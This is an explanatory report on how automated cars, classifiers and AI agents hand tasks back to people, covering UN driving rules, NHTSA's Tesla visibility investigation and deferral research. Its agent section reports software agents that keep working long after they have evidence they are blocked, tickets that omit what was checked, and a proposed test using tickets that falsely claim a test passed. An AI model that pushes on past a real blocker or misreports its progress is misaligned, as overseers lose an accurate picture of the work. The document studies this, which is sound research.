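In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

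The new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on carmakers' safety management, their documented case that a system is safe, and monitoring of cars in use, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A draft of the global text required immediate feedback on whether a user's attempt to switch on a feature had succeeded, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Users would learn from this whether the car is driving itself, but not why it might later stop doing so.

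Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed changes that come closer to requiring the car to give reasons. According to GlobalAutoRegs's (2026) summary of their October 2026 documents, a car that called off a handover would have to tell the user promptly that it had done so and why. For example, a driver who was slow to respond would learn why the car was stopping instead of handing over. This requirement would not cover why the car began the handover.

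Another of their proposals would make clear that telling a driver to prepare for a takeover doesn't start the handover procedure. Carmakers could then warn drivers early without starting the countdown to the handover. In the experiment by Wiehr and colleagues, drivers valued an early notice much more than an explanation, so this change might help them more than a rule requiring explanations. The same countries also want the car to stop itself, rather than ask the driver to take over, when there isn't enough time for a safe handover.

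Some of the proposals would bring the new rules up to the standard of Regulation No. 157, which already requires that urgent requests escalate and that other activities on the car's displays stop. This matters because carmakers may be able to choose between the two regulations. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation No. 157 if it were already approved under the new regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance on applying the new rules, submitted for the forum's November 2026 session, also covers interactions between the car and its users.

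Level 2 systems have a separate rule, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which came into force in September 2024 and is published in the Official Journal of the European Union. It covers driver assistance, so it doesn't govern requests to a driver who was free to look away.

### Whether the rules should prescribe reasons

Regulators have some grounds to require more than a picture of hands on a wheel. The car already has to sort its takeover requests into categories, so it has some information about the cause. Carmakers free to choose the wording may also keep it vague to protect drivers' trust. People who rent or share cars would benefit from messages that mean the same thing in every model, just as they do from standard warning symbols.

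The objection that words take too long is weaker for these cars than for the simulated ones, because the driver normally has at least ten seconds, and the car keeps driving in the meantime.

However, the experiments haven't shown that telling drivers the cause of a takeover request reliably makes takeovers safer, and a legal duty to do so should rest on better evidence than drivers' preferences. A mandatory explanation could also compete with information the driver needs more. If regulators fixed the wording now, they might make a poor message compulsory for years.

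Some cars may be unable to determine the reason for a takeover request. In a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raises concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. People have limited insight into how such a model reaches its decisions, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. If the law required a reason for every request, a carmaker might add software that produces a plausible sentence without identifying the true cause.

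A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. For planned events, the car can identify the cause well before the request and is unlikely to be wrong. Regulators could require an early notice such as "Approved road ends in 2 km", which would give the driver two minutes' warning at 60 km/h. For failures, the car could report which function was affected once the driver was safely in control, or state that it could not identify the cause. Carmakers could still decide whether to include a reason in the urgent request itself, and could test their wording with drivers before seeking approval.

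## Sensor loss the car does not report: the Tesla reduced-visibility investigation

UN Regulation No. 157 requires Level 3 cars to indicate certain failures, but a car can only report a failure it has detected. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Teslas that crashed in glare, fog or dust. The investigation now focuses on whether the cars detect that their cameras are impaired and warn the driver in time.

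### Cameras that have to detect their own impairment

The investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and its earlier "Beta" version. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and motorways, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. It relies entirely on cameras, as Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla introduced "degradation detection" as part of this change. This software is meant to recognise when conditions have impaired the cameras and warn the driver.

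That is difficult because the software has to judge the cameras by the images they produce. If a cloud of dust hides a truck, the image looks much like one of an empty road on a hazy day. Radar could detect the truck, although it can fail too, as it did in the rain in Seppelt and Lee's cruise control experiment. NHTSA has asked Tesla for all materials related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

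### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

NHTSA's investigation began with four crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the problem as the system's failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In the most serious crash, a Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. Tesla had reported all four crashes under an order that covers all carmakers, according to Fortune's *Fog dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024). Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day.

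On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the preliminary evaluation, PE24031, to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to an estimated 3,203,754. The stated problem narrowed to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA listed nine incidents, one of them fatal, and was reviewing six more that might be related.

NHTSA says that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher.

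Tesla's analysis is that its update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three crashes, and it gives no reason to expect a different outcome in the other six. When the engineering analysis began, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA calls the problem an "alleged defect" and says the data "raise concerns", which falls short of finding a defect. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, an engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall. NHTSA can also close one without a recall. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which includes events up to October 2026, lists no recall from this investigation.

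### Where a warning can fail

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), covers every stage from the camera image to the driver's response. A warning can fail at any of these stages.

NHTSA asks how long the software takes to recognise the problem after fog or dust comes into view, how soon an alert follows, and how long after the alert the system switches off. These delays add up. Suppose a car enters a dust cloud six seconds from a stopped vehicle. If the software takes 2.5 seconds to recognise the dust and another second to alert the driver, 2.5 seconds remain. A driver with the average takeover time from Liang and colleagues' review, 2.72 seconds, would hit the vehicle before braking.

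Tesla also has to set a threshold for the alert. NHTSA asks for the confidence value that triggers each one, and for counts of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms. Suppose a car drives 1,000 clear stretches of road and 20 on which its cameras are impaired:

| Threshold for an alert | Correct alerts | False alarms | Impaired stretches with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 50 | 2 |
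| High | 12 | 5 | 8 |

With the high threshold, drivers get a quarter as many alerts, and most of them are correct, but they get no warning on four times as many impaired stretches. False alarms are harmful too, since Tijerina and colleagues found that drivers responded less to notifications that were often unnecessary. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections.

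Drivers may not notice even a correct alert. According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking through the windscreen can easily miss a silent message on a screen, though Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, for example if the old alert was startling drivers when they didn't need to act. NHTSA asks for Tesla's reasons and any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise when to intervene. It also asks whether drivers can swipe alerts away or turn them off.

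Finally, the driver has to understand the alert and act. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. A cabin camera monitors whether the driver is paying attention, but Digital Trends, citing Tesla's manual, reports that this monitoring doesn't work when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can therefore impair the road-facing cameras and, if the driver puts on sunglasses, disable the attention monitoring at the same time.

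### Tesla's position and the driver's duty

Tesla says that FSD handles most of the driving but that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to a Reuters report relayed in FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. This fits FSD's Level 2 classification, and an attentive driver can make up for a missing warning. Digital Trends describes a driver who said that FSD failed to slow down for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved at the last moment.

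But drivers who can see fog don't necessarily know how it affects the car. In Kunze's experiment, drivers without the heartbeat display looked at the road barely more in thick fog than in clear air. They were free to do other things, so Tesla drivers, who are supposed to watch the road, should be more attentive. Still, the result suggests that designers can't rely on the weather alone to alert drivers.

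Tesla's publicity also makes it harder for drivers to judge when they need to step in. In the July letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. Tesla wrote in one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in another that FSD "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes FSD works in all conditions has little reason to watch more closely when the sun is low.

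Tesla also argues that it has improved the technology. NHTSA's summary closing the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), cites a claim from an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim and the versions of FSD that include the feature. Even if the claim is correct, the feature would not obviously help in thick dust, which can block the light coming from the vehicle ahead.

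Tesla began rolling out FSD version 15 on 21 November 2026, claiming "25x better handling of safety critical cases". According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), the company hasn't said what it compared the new version with. Tesla also reports about 6 million miles per major collision with FSD on, compared with 660,000 for the average US driver, but nobody has independently audited these figures. Even if they are right, an average over all driving can't show whether FSD warns drivers in fog, because fog is rare enough that a serious problem there might hardly change the average.

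### Missing, late and unexplained warnings

A warning can be missing, late or unexplained, and each problem needs a different remedy. NHTSA's published documents cover the first two problems more than the third.

| Problem | What the driver gets | What NHTSA has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Missing warning | No alert while the cameras are impaired | It happened, but not in how many crashes |
| Late warning | An alert just before the crash | It happened, but not how many seconds before |
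| Warning without a reason | An alert that doesn't name the cause | Not what any alert in the crashes said |

NHTSA links failures to detect and failures to alert in time with "and/or", so its summaries don't show how many of the nine drivers got no warning. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for the number and type of visibility alerts on each drive that ended in a crash, and the time between the last alert and the impact.

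A warning can also be missing either because the software didn't detect the impairment or because it detected it without telling the driver. The letter lists "Non-Driver Facing" as an alert type, which suggests that NHTSA considers the second possible. A better detector would fix the first problem, while the second might need only a lower threshold or a message on the screen. Outsiders can't tell which occurred without the car's logs.

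How to fix a late warning depends on why it was late. Faster detection would have helped if the cameras had been impaired for 20 seconds. But if the car drove into a wall of dust two seconds before the crash, even an immediate alert would have come too late, and the car would have had to slow down before reaching the dust.

"FSD Degraded" describes the system's state but not the cause. A fuller message, such as "Low sun is blinding the front camera", would help drivers predict when the trouble might end and when to expect it again. It would help less in the last seconds before a crash, when the driver most needs to know about the vehicle ahead, because FSD can't mention a vehicle it has lost track of.

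The public documents also can't show that a timely warning would have prevented any of the nine crashes, because that depends partly on where the drivers were looking.

### What a driver can infer from silence

Drivers can't see how well degradation detection works. They see an alert or no alert, and may reasonably take the absence of one as a sign that the cameras are working. How far they should rely on it depends on the conditions. Let *d* be the share of road stretches on which the cameras are impaired, *h* the share of impairments the software detects, and *f* the share of clear stretches on which it gives a false alarm. Then

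chance of impairment when there is no alert = *d*(1 − *h*) / [*d*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)]

The following examples use invented figures, with *f* at 1%:

| Conditions | Cameras impaired (*d*) | Impairments detected (*h*) | Chance of impairment without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Low sun ahead | 50% | 90% | 9% |
| Low sun ahead, weak detection | 50% | 30% | 41% |

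On ordinary days, the car's sensors are unimpaired 999 out of every 1,000 times it gives no warning, so drivers learn to rely on the absence of a warning. In low sun, the sensors could be impaired nearly half the time when there is no warning. If the software detected no impairments and gave no false alarms, the formula would reduce to *d*, and drivers would learn nothing from the absence of a warning.

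Drivers won't necessarily correct this mistake through experience. When the cameras are impaired on an empty road and no alert appears, nothing happens, and the driver never finds out. NHTSA lists no owner complaints among the reports behind the engineering analysis. That could mean that such failures are rare, or that drivers notice them only when something is in the way. A confidence figure that is too high misleads drivers in a similar way, though investigators can at least compare it with the car's performance.

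When the car gives no warning, a realistic display could reassure drivers even more. Version 15 of FSD replaces the computer graphics on the centre screen with "Reality View", a generated video of the car's surroundings as if from a camera above it. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, Tesla says the network that drives the car also produces the video. If glare makes that network miss a truck ahead, the video might show a convincing empty road. A driver might doubt a crude drawing with the truck missing more readily than realistic video.

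Carmakers can warn drivers about some conditions without waiting for the cameras to detect them. A car can calculate from the time, its location and its direction of travel when it will face a low sun, and weather reports can indicate fog. The car could then tell the driver in advance that its cameras may miss stopped vehicles on the next stretch. Some of these warnings would be unnecessary, so they would need a less urgent signal than an alert about a detected failure. NHTSA has asked Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognise, and Tesla could give drivers the same information before they first switch FSD on.

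## AI systems that pass a decision or task back to a person

A program that sorts medical scans can leave the unclear ones to a doctor, and an AI agent that writes software can stop and ask an engineer for help. Researchers call this deferral. For decades they mainly studied when a system should defer, and only recently began testing what it should tell the person who takes over.

### When a classifier should defer

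A classifier assigns each case to a category, for example by labelling a photo "animal" or "no animal". The simplest deferral rule is Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper by C. Chow. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and passing the case to a person costs *c*. If the classifier's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average costs are

answer: 1 − *p*

defer: *c*

The classifier should therefore answer only if *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), *c* is 0.2, so the classifier answers only when it is more than 80% sure, and it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96% sure.

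*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's rule assumes the person is always right. In the intervention rule for drivers, this would mean setting the driver's chance of failure to zero.

Learning to defer drops that assumption. The system also estimates *r*, the chance that the person would get this particular case right, so the cost of deferring becomes (1 − *r*) + *c*. Take two photos on which the classifier is 70% sure, with *c* still at 0.2:

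| Photo | Person's chance of being right | Cost of answering | Cost of deferring, Chow's rule | Cost of deferring, learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant animal in daylight | 98% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Blurred shape at night | 60% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Chow's rule defers both photos to a person, while learning to defer hands over only the first, because a person would probably do worse than the classifier on the second. If the only goal is to minimize errors, the best policy is to follow the person or the classifier, whichever is more likely to be right. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends this result to several experts.

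*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that a classifier can't adapt to a person's strengths if it is trained first and then compared with a separate estimate of the person's accuracy. If people easily recognise animals in daylight, a classifier of limited capacity should concentrate on the night photos. It can do that only if it learns to classify and to defer at the same time.

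Both rules determine who answers, but neither specifies what to tell the person. Researchers often evaluated them with answers that people had given earlier while working alone, which assumes that people would answer the same way after a deferral. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way of testing AI systems before companies use them, objects that a deferral rate does not show what happens to the deferred cases.

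### Four ways to present a deferred photo

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) was apparently the first close test of how the message affects people's answers. The study used photos from camera traps in the Serengeti, which take a picture when something moves nearby. Most of the photos show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. The classifier scored each photo from 0 to 1 and deferred when the score fell within a range the researchers had set to defer about 1% of photos. It was right on 97.8% of the photos it kept, but on only 57.7% of those it deferred.

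In the experiment, 198 people each judged 80 deferred photos, 20 with each of four messages. The classifier was wrong about half of these photos.

| What people were told | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| The AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues show the last two results only in a chart, so those numbers come from the averages they published for pairs of conditions.

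Telling people that the AI had deferred helped them, but showing them its prediction made them less accurate. Showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photos the classifier got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People already tended to agree with the classifier when it was right, so a correct prediction could help them less than a wrong one could hurt them.

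The net loss is 1.8 points with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. In practice, it would probably be smaller, about 0.7 points, because the classifier got 57.7% of the deferred photos right.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral notice made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult photo. The study did not measure how long people looked at the photos, so this is a guess. People also saw the notice on only half of their photos. A reviewer in a real conservation project would see only deferred photos, so the notice would appear on every one and might soon stop having any effect.

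### How deferral changes people's mistakes

A later experiment found that telling clinicians an AI model is deferring to them can do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, alone or together, and each needs different treatment. An AI model rated how likely each cause was. For about half the clinicians, the researchers hid the wrong ratings and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The results below cover only the conditions whose ratings were hidden from this group.

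| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's ratings, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice of deferral | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the ratings prevented the unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed ones as when they saw the ratings. Some may have taken the notice to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the ratings still shown made the other conditions come to mind more easily. This couldn't have happened with the wildlife photos, where the AI made only one prediction. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also explain part of the increase in missed treatments.

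The mix of deferred cases can mislead people too. Classifiers tend to be less sure about cases in rare categories, so they defer them more often. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer category.

Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people sort 150 photos of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the photos showed smooth ones, but 62% when nine in ten were smooth. In the groups shown a lopsided mix, people were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run of identical ones. They may have expected a more even mix and doubted their own judgment. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the cases an AI passes to them may be mostly of one kind, but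 did not test such a warning.

Deferral can also change how people respond to an AI's advice on other cases. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions. For one group, the AI answered "No advice available" on two of the first six. On the last two decisions, people in this group who considered themselves experts switched to the AI's recommendation 53% of the time, compared with 38% for self-described experts whose AI had always given advice. Among everyone else, the rate was 68% in the group whose AI had sometimes withheld advice and 73% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

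Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase among self-rated experts to the effort they saved by having less advice to weigh. But on two decisions, the AI that always gave advice recommended a different good option even to people who had already chosen well. Self-rated experts may instead have tired of being repeatedly contradicted.

### When a language model says it isn't sure

A language model can also give an answer while expressing doubt about it. The reader must then decide whether to accept the answer or check it, much as a driver with a confidence display must decide whether to look up at the road.

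In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge whether a language model's answer is right. Across the experiments, 301 participants read a model's explanations of its answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

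The researchers also had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers made more realistic estimates and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but how readers respond to the wording has probably changed less.

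Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an AI's answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those with "I am certain it's". "I would answer it's" expresses no level of confidence, yet people relied on it 68% of the time, as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's". A model that leaves out its doubts may therefore seem fairly confident.

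Experiments suggest that expressions of doubt can reduce excessive reliance. In a 2024 study by Kim and others, cited by Wolczynski and colleagues, first-person statements of uncertainty had this effect when people were looking up facts.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found in a large experiment that marking the doubtful parts of an answer did not work better than a general statement of uncertainty, even though the marks show readers what to check. Marks on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often, without helping them detect its errors. Marks on the relationships stated in an answer made people follow fewer links and run fewer web searches. Readers may have assumed the unmarked parts had already been checked.

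Explaining why a model is uncertain may add little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. The drivers in Körber's study also reported no more trust after hearing why they had to take over. Neither result shows whether the explanation helped people find the problem.

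### Software agents that stop and ask

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running tests. It can meet an obstacle that only a person can remove, such as a folder it has no permission to change. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, added such obstacles to 102 software repair tasks and tested eight AI models in 19,371 runs. They marked the step at which each agent had enough evidence that it needed help.

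When a task required outside help, agents had enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then continued for another 39 steps on average, and 34% reached the 80-step limit, although they could already have stopped and marked the work as unverified.

Giving agents a tool for asking a person for help reduced the extra steps to 17.5 and the share of runs that hit the limit to 6.7%. Use of the tool varied widely. GPT-5.6 Terra asked for help in 94% of the runs that required it, while the smaller of two Qwen3-Coder models did so in 20%. Agents rarely asked too early. In ten runs, they gave up on a fault that would have cleared if they had tried again.

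When an agent asked for help, it wrote a ticket with the reason and the state of the work. A language model rated 3,149 tickets:

| Part of the ticket | Tickets with complete information |
|---|---|
| What blocked the agent | 99.7% |
| What help it needs | 100% |
| When work can resume | 99.6% |
| What it has done and checked so far | 64.3% |

Overall, the rater judged that 74% of the tickets gave the recipient enough information to act immediately. Agents that frequently asked for help did not necessarily write good tickets. Kimi K2.5 asked in 82% of the runs that required help, but only 53% of its tickets gave enough information.

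The rater, GPT-5.6 Terra, was also one of the eight models that wrote tickets, and it gave its own the best scores. It was not told which model had written each ticket, but it may have given higher scores to writing like its own. A stronger test would have engineers use the tickets.

Chen and colleagues came closer to that in a second experiment. When the smaller Qwen3-Coder model had collected enough evidence, a monitoring program prompted it to review what it could still do. Requests for help rose from 16% to 43% of runs, and completed repairs rose from 8% to 22%. But a script removed the obstacle after each request, regardless of the ticket's contents. The experiment therefore shows the value of asking, but it didn't test whether the explanation improved anyone's next decision.

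Recent proposals for better handovers leave the same question open. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) would give the recipient the conversation, partial results, the state of the task when it failed and a summary of why the agent stopped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the original goal word for word and suggested next steps, clearly labelled as suggestions.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) reports that two commercial systems, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, pass the conversation history to staff when they hand over a case, and that Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. It found no sign that these handovers test whether the staff member has understood the case.

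### Which lessons from driving carry over

The people who take over from AI systems work under very different conditions:

| | Driver | Photo reviewer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Seconds | Usually minutes or more | Usually minutes or hours |
| What the person can inspect | The road | The photo | Files and logs, with access |
| What happens meanwhile | The car keeps moving | Usually nothing | The agent can usually wait |

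The most useful messages to drivers told them where to look, which wasn't always at the cause of the takeover. Telling people that the AI deferred, or what it predicted, doesn't do this. A frame around the part of a photo that confused the classifier might, but Bondi and colleagues did not test one. Marks can also make people check less, as some did in the language-model experiment. People with no time pressure can be asked to judge the whole case before seeing the marks, but a driver with seven seconds doesn't have time for that.

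A reason also has to be specific. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for teams of people and agents, an agent that declines to answer chooses a category such as "insufficient evidence". These categories are useful for counting problems, but the recipient learns little more from "insufficient evidence" than a driver would from "unplanned event". If the agent said "the two invoices show different totals", the recipient would know what to compare.

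Deferral can remove most of the work of monitoring an AI system. Bondi and colleagues estimate that people would spend at most three hours a month reviewing the photos a classifier defers to them, compared with 302 hours reviewing every photo. Unlike a driver with the heartbeat display, a photo reviewer can ignore the classifier until it defers. An agent saves its user much less effort if the user has to approve or watch every step.

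Agents can also ask a question without handing over the whole task. In an example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a customer has two orders and mentions cancelling one. The agent asks a member of staff what to do and follows a default if nobody answers in time. The agent needs a cautious default, such as leaving both orders in place, because the staff member may not have seen the question. A Level 3 car similarly stops when its driver doesn't respond.

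**Undetected failure.** This problem carries over from driving almost unchanged. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) notes that learning to defer bypasses the person entirely on every case that the system keeps. That saves hours, but it also means that nobody catches the system's errors in those cases. In Bondi's test set of about 150,000 photos, the classifier deferred 1,297. At the published accuracy rates, it got about 550 of those wrong, along with about 3,300 of the photos it kept. So roughly six in seven of its errors were in photos that nobody would have reviewed. As with a Tesla that gives no alert, a person can't tell from the absence of a deferral whether the system is right.

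Unlike a driver, an organisation can address this by checking a random sample of the cases the system kept. At an error rate of 2.2%, a sample of 1,000 photos would contain about 22 errors. Software agents often have a different problem, which a better detector would not fix. Chen's agents usually had the evidence that they were stuck but did not act on it.

An engineer can spend two minutes on a ticket, which removes the main objection to long messages. But the work may be harder to reconstruct than a traffic scene. An agent that carried on for the average time in Chen's experiment would leave a record of about 46 steps, which would take 23 minutes to read at 30 seconds a step.

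A good summary could save most of that time. But readers in Steyvers's experiments trusted longer explanations more, so an engineer who reads a long, fluent ticket could wrongly believe that the agent had tested its work thoroughly.

### When the person can't see for themselves

A driver who gets a poor explanation can still look at the road, but a staff member who takes over a customer's complaint from an AI agent may have only the agent's summary. If the agent writes that the customer wants a refund when they asked for a replacement, nothing else on the screen may reveal the mistake. Reading the full conversation would reveal it, but would take the time the summary was supposed to save. If the summary linked each claim to the relevant message, the staff member could check the important points quickly.

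Agents also leave changes behind when they hand back a task. A driver who takes back control can see the car's speed and position, but an agent may have edited six files, tested two of them and sent an email before it stopped. The engineer can find the edits by comparing versions of the files, but can't tell from them which files the agent tested. The tickets often have gaps in their account of progress, and these gaps are more serious because the missing information is the hardest for the engineer to recover.

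Unlike a driver, a person who receives a task from an AI agent can remove the obstacle and hand the task back. For example, an engineer can restore the agent's access to a folder without taking over the repair. The engineer may then need only the agent's request and the condition for resuming work. A progress report matters more when the engineer has to finish the repair.

An experiment could test both situations by giving engineers the same blocked tasks with different tickets. Some tickets would describe only the obstacle, others would add the agent's progress, and others would also link each claim to the record. A few tickets would falsely report that a test had passed. Researchers would measure whether each engineer's first action was right and how long it took. If engineers with the most detailed tickets worked fastest but missed the false reports most often, the extra detail would have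 saved them time by discouraging them from checking.
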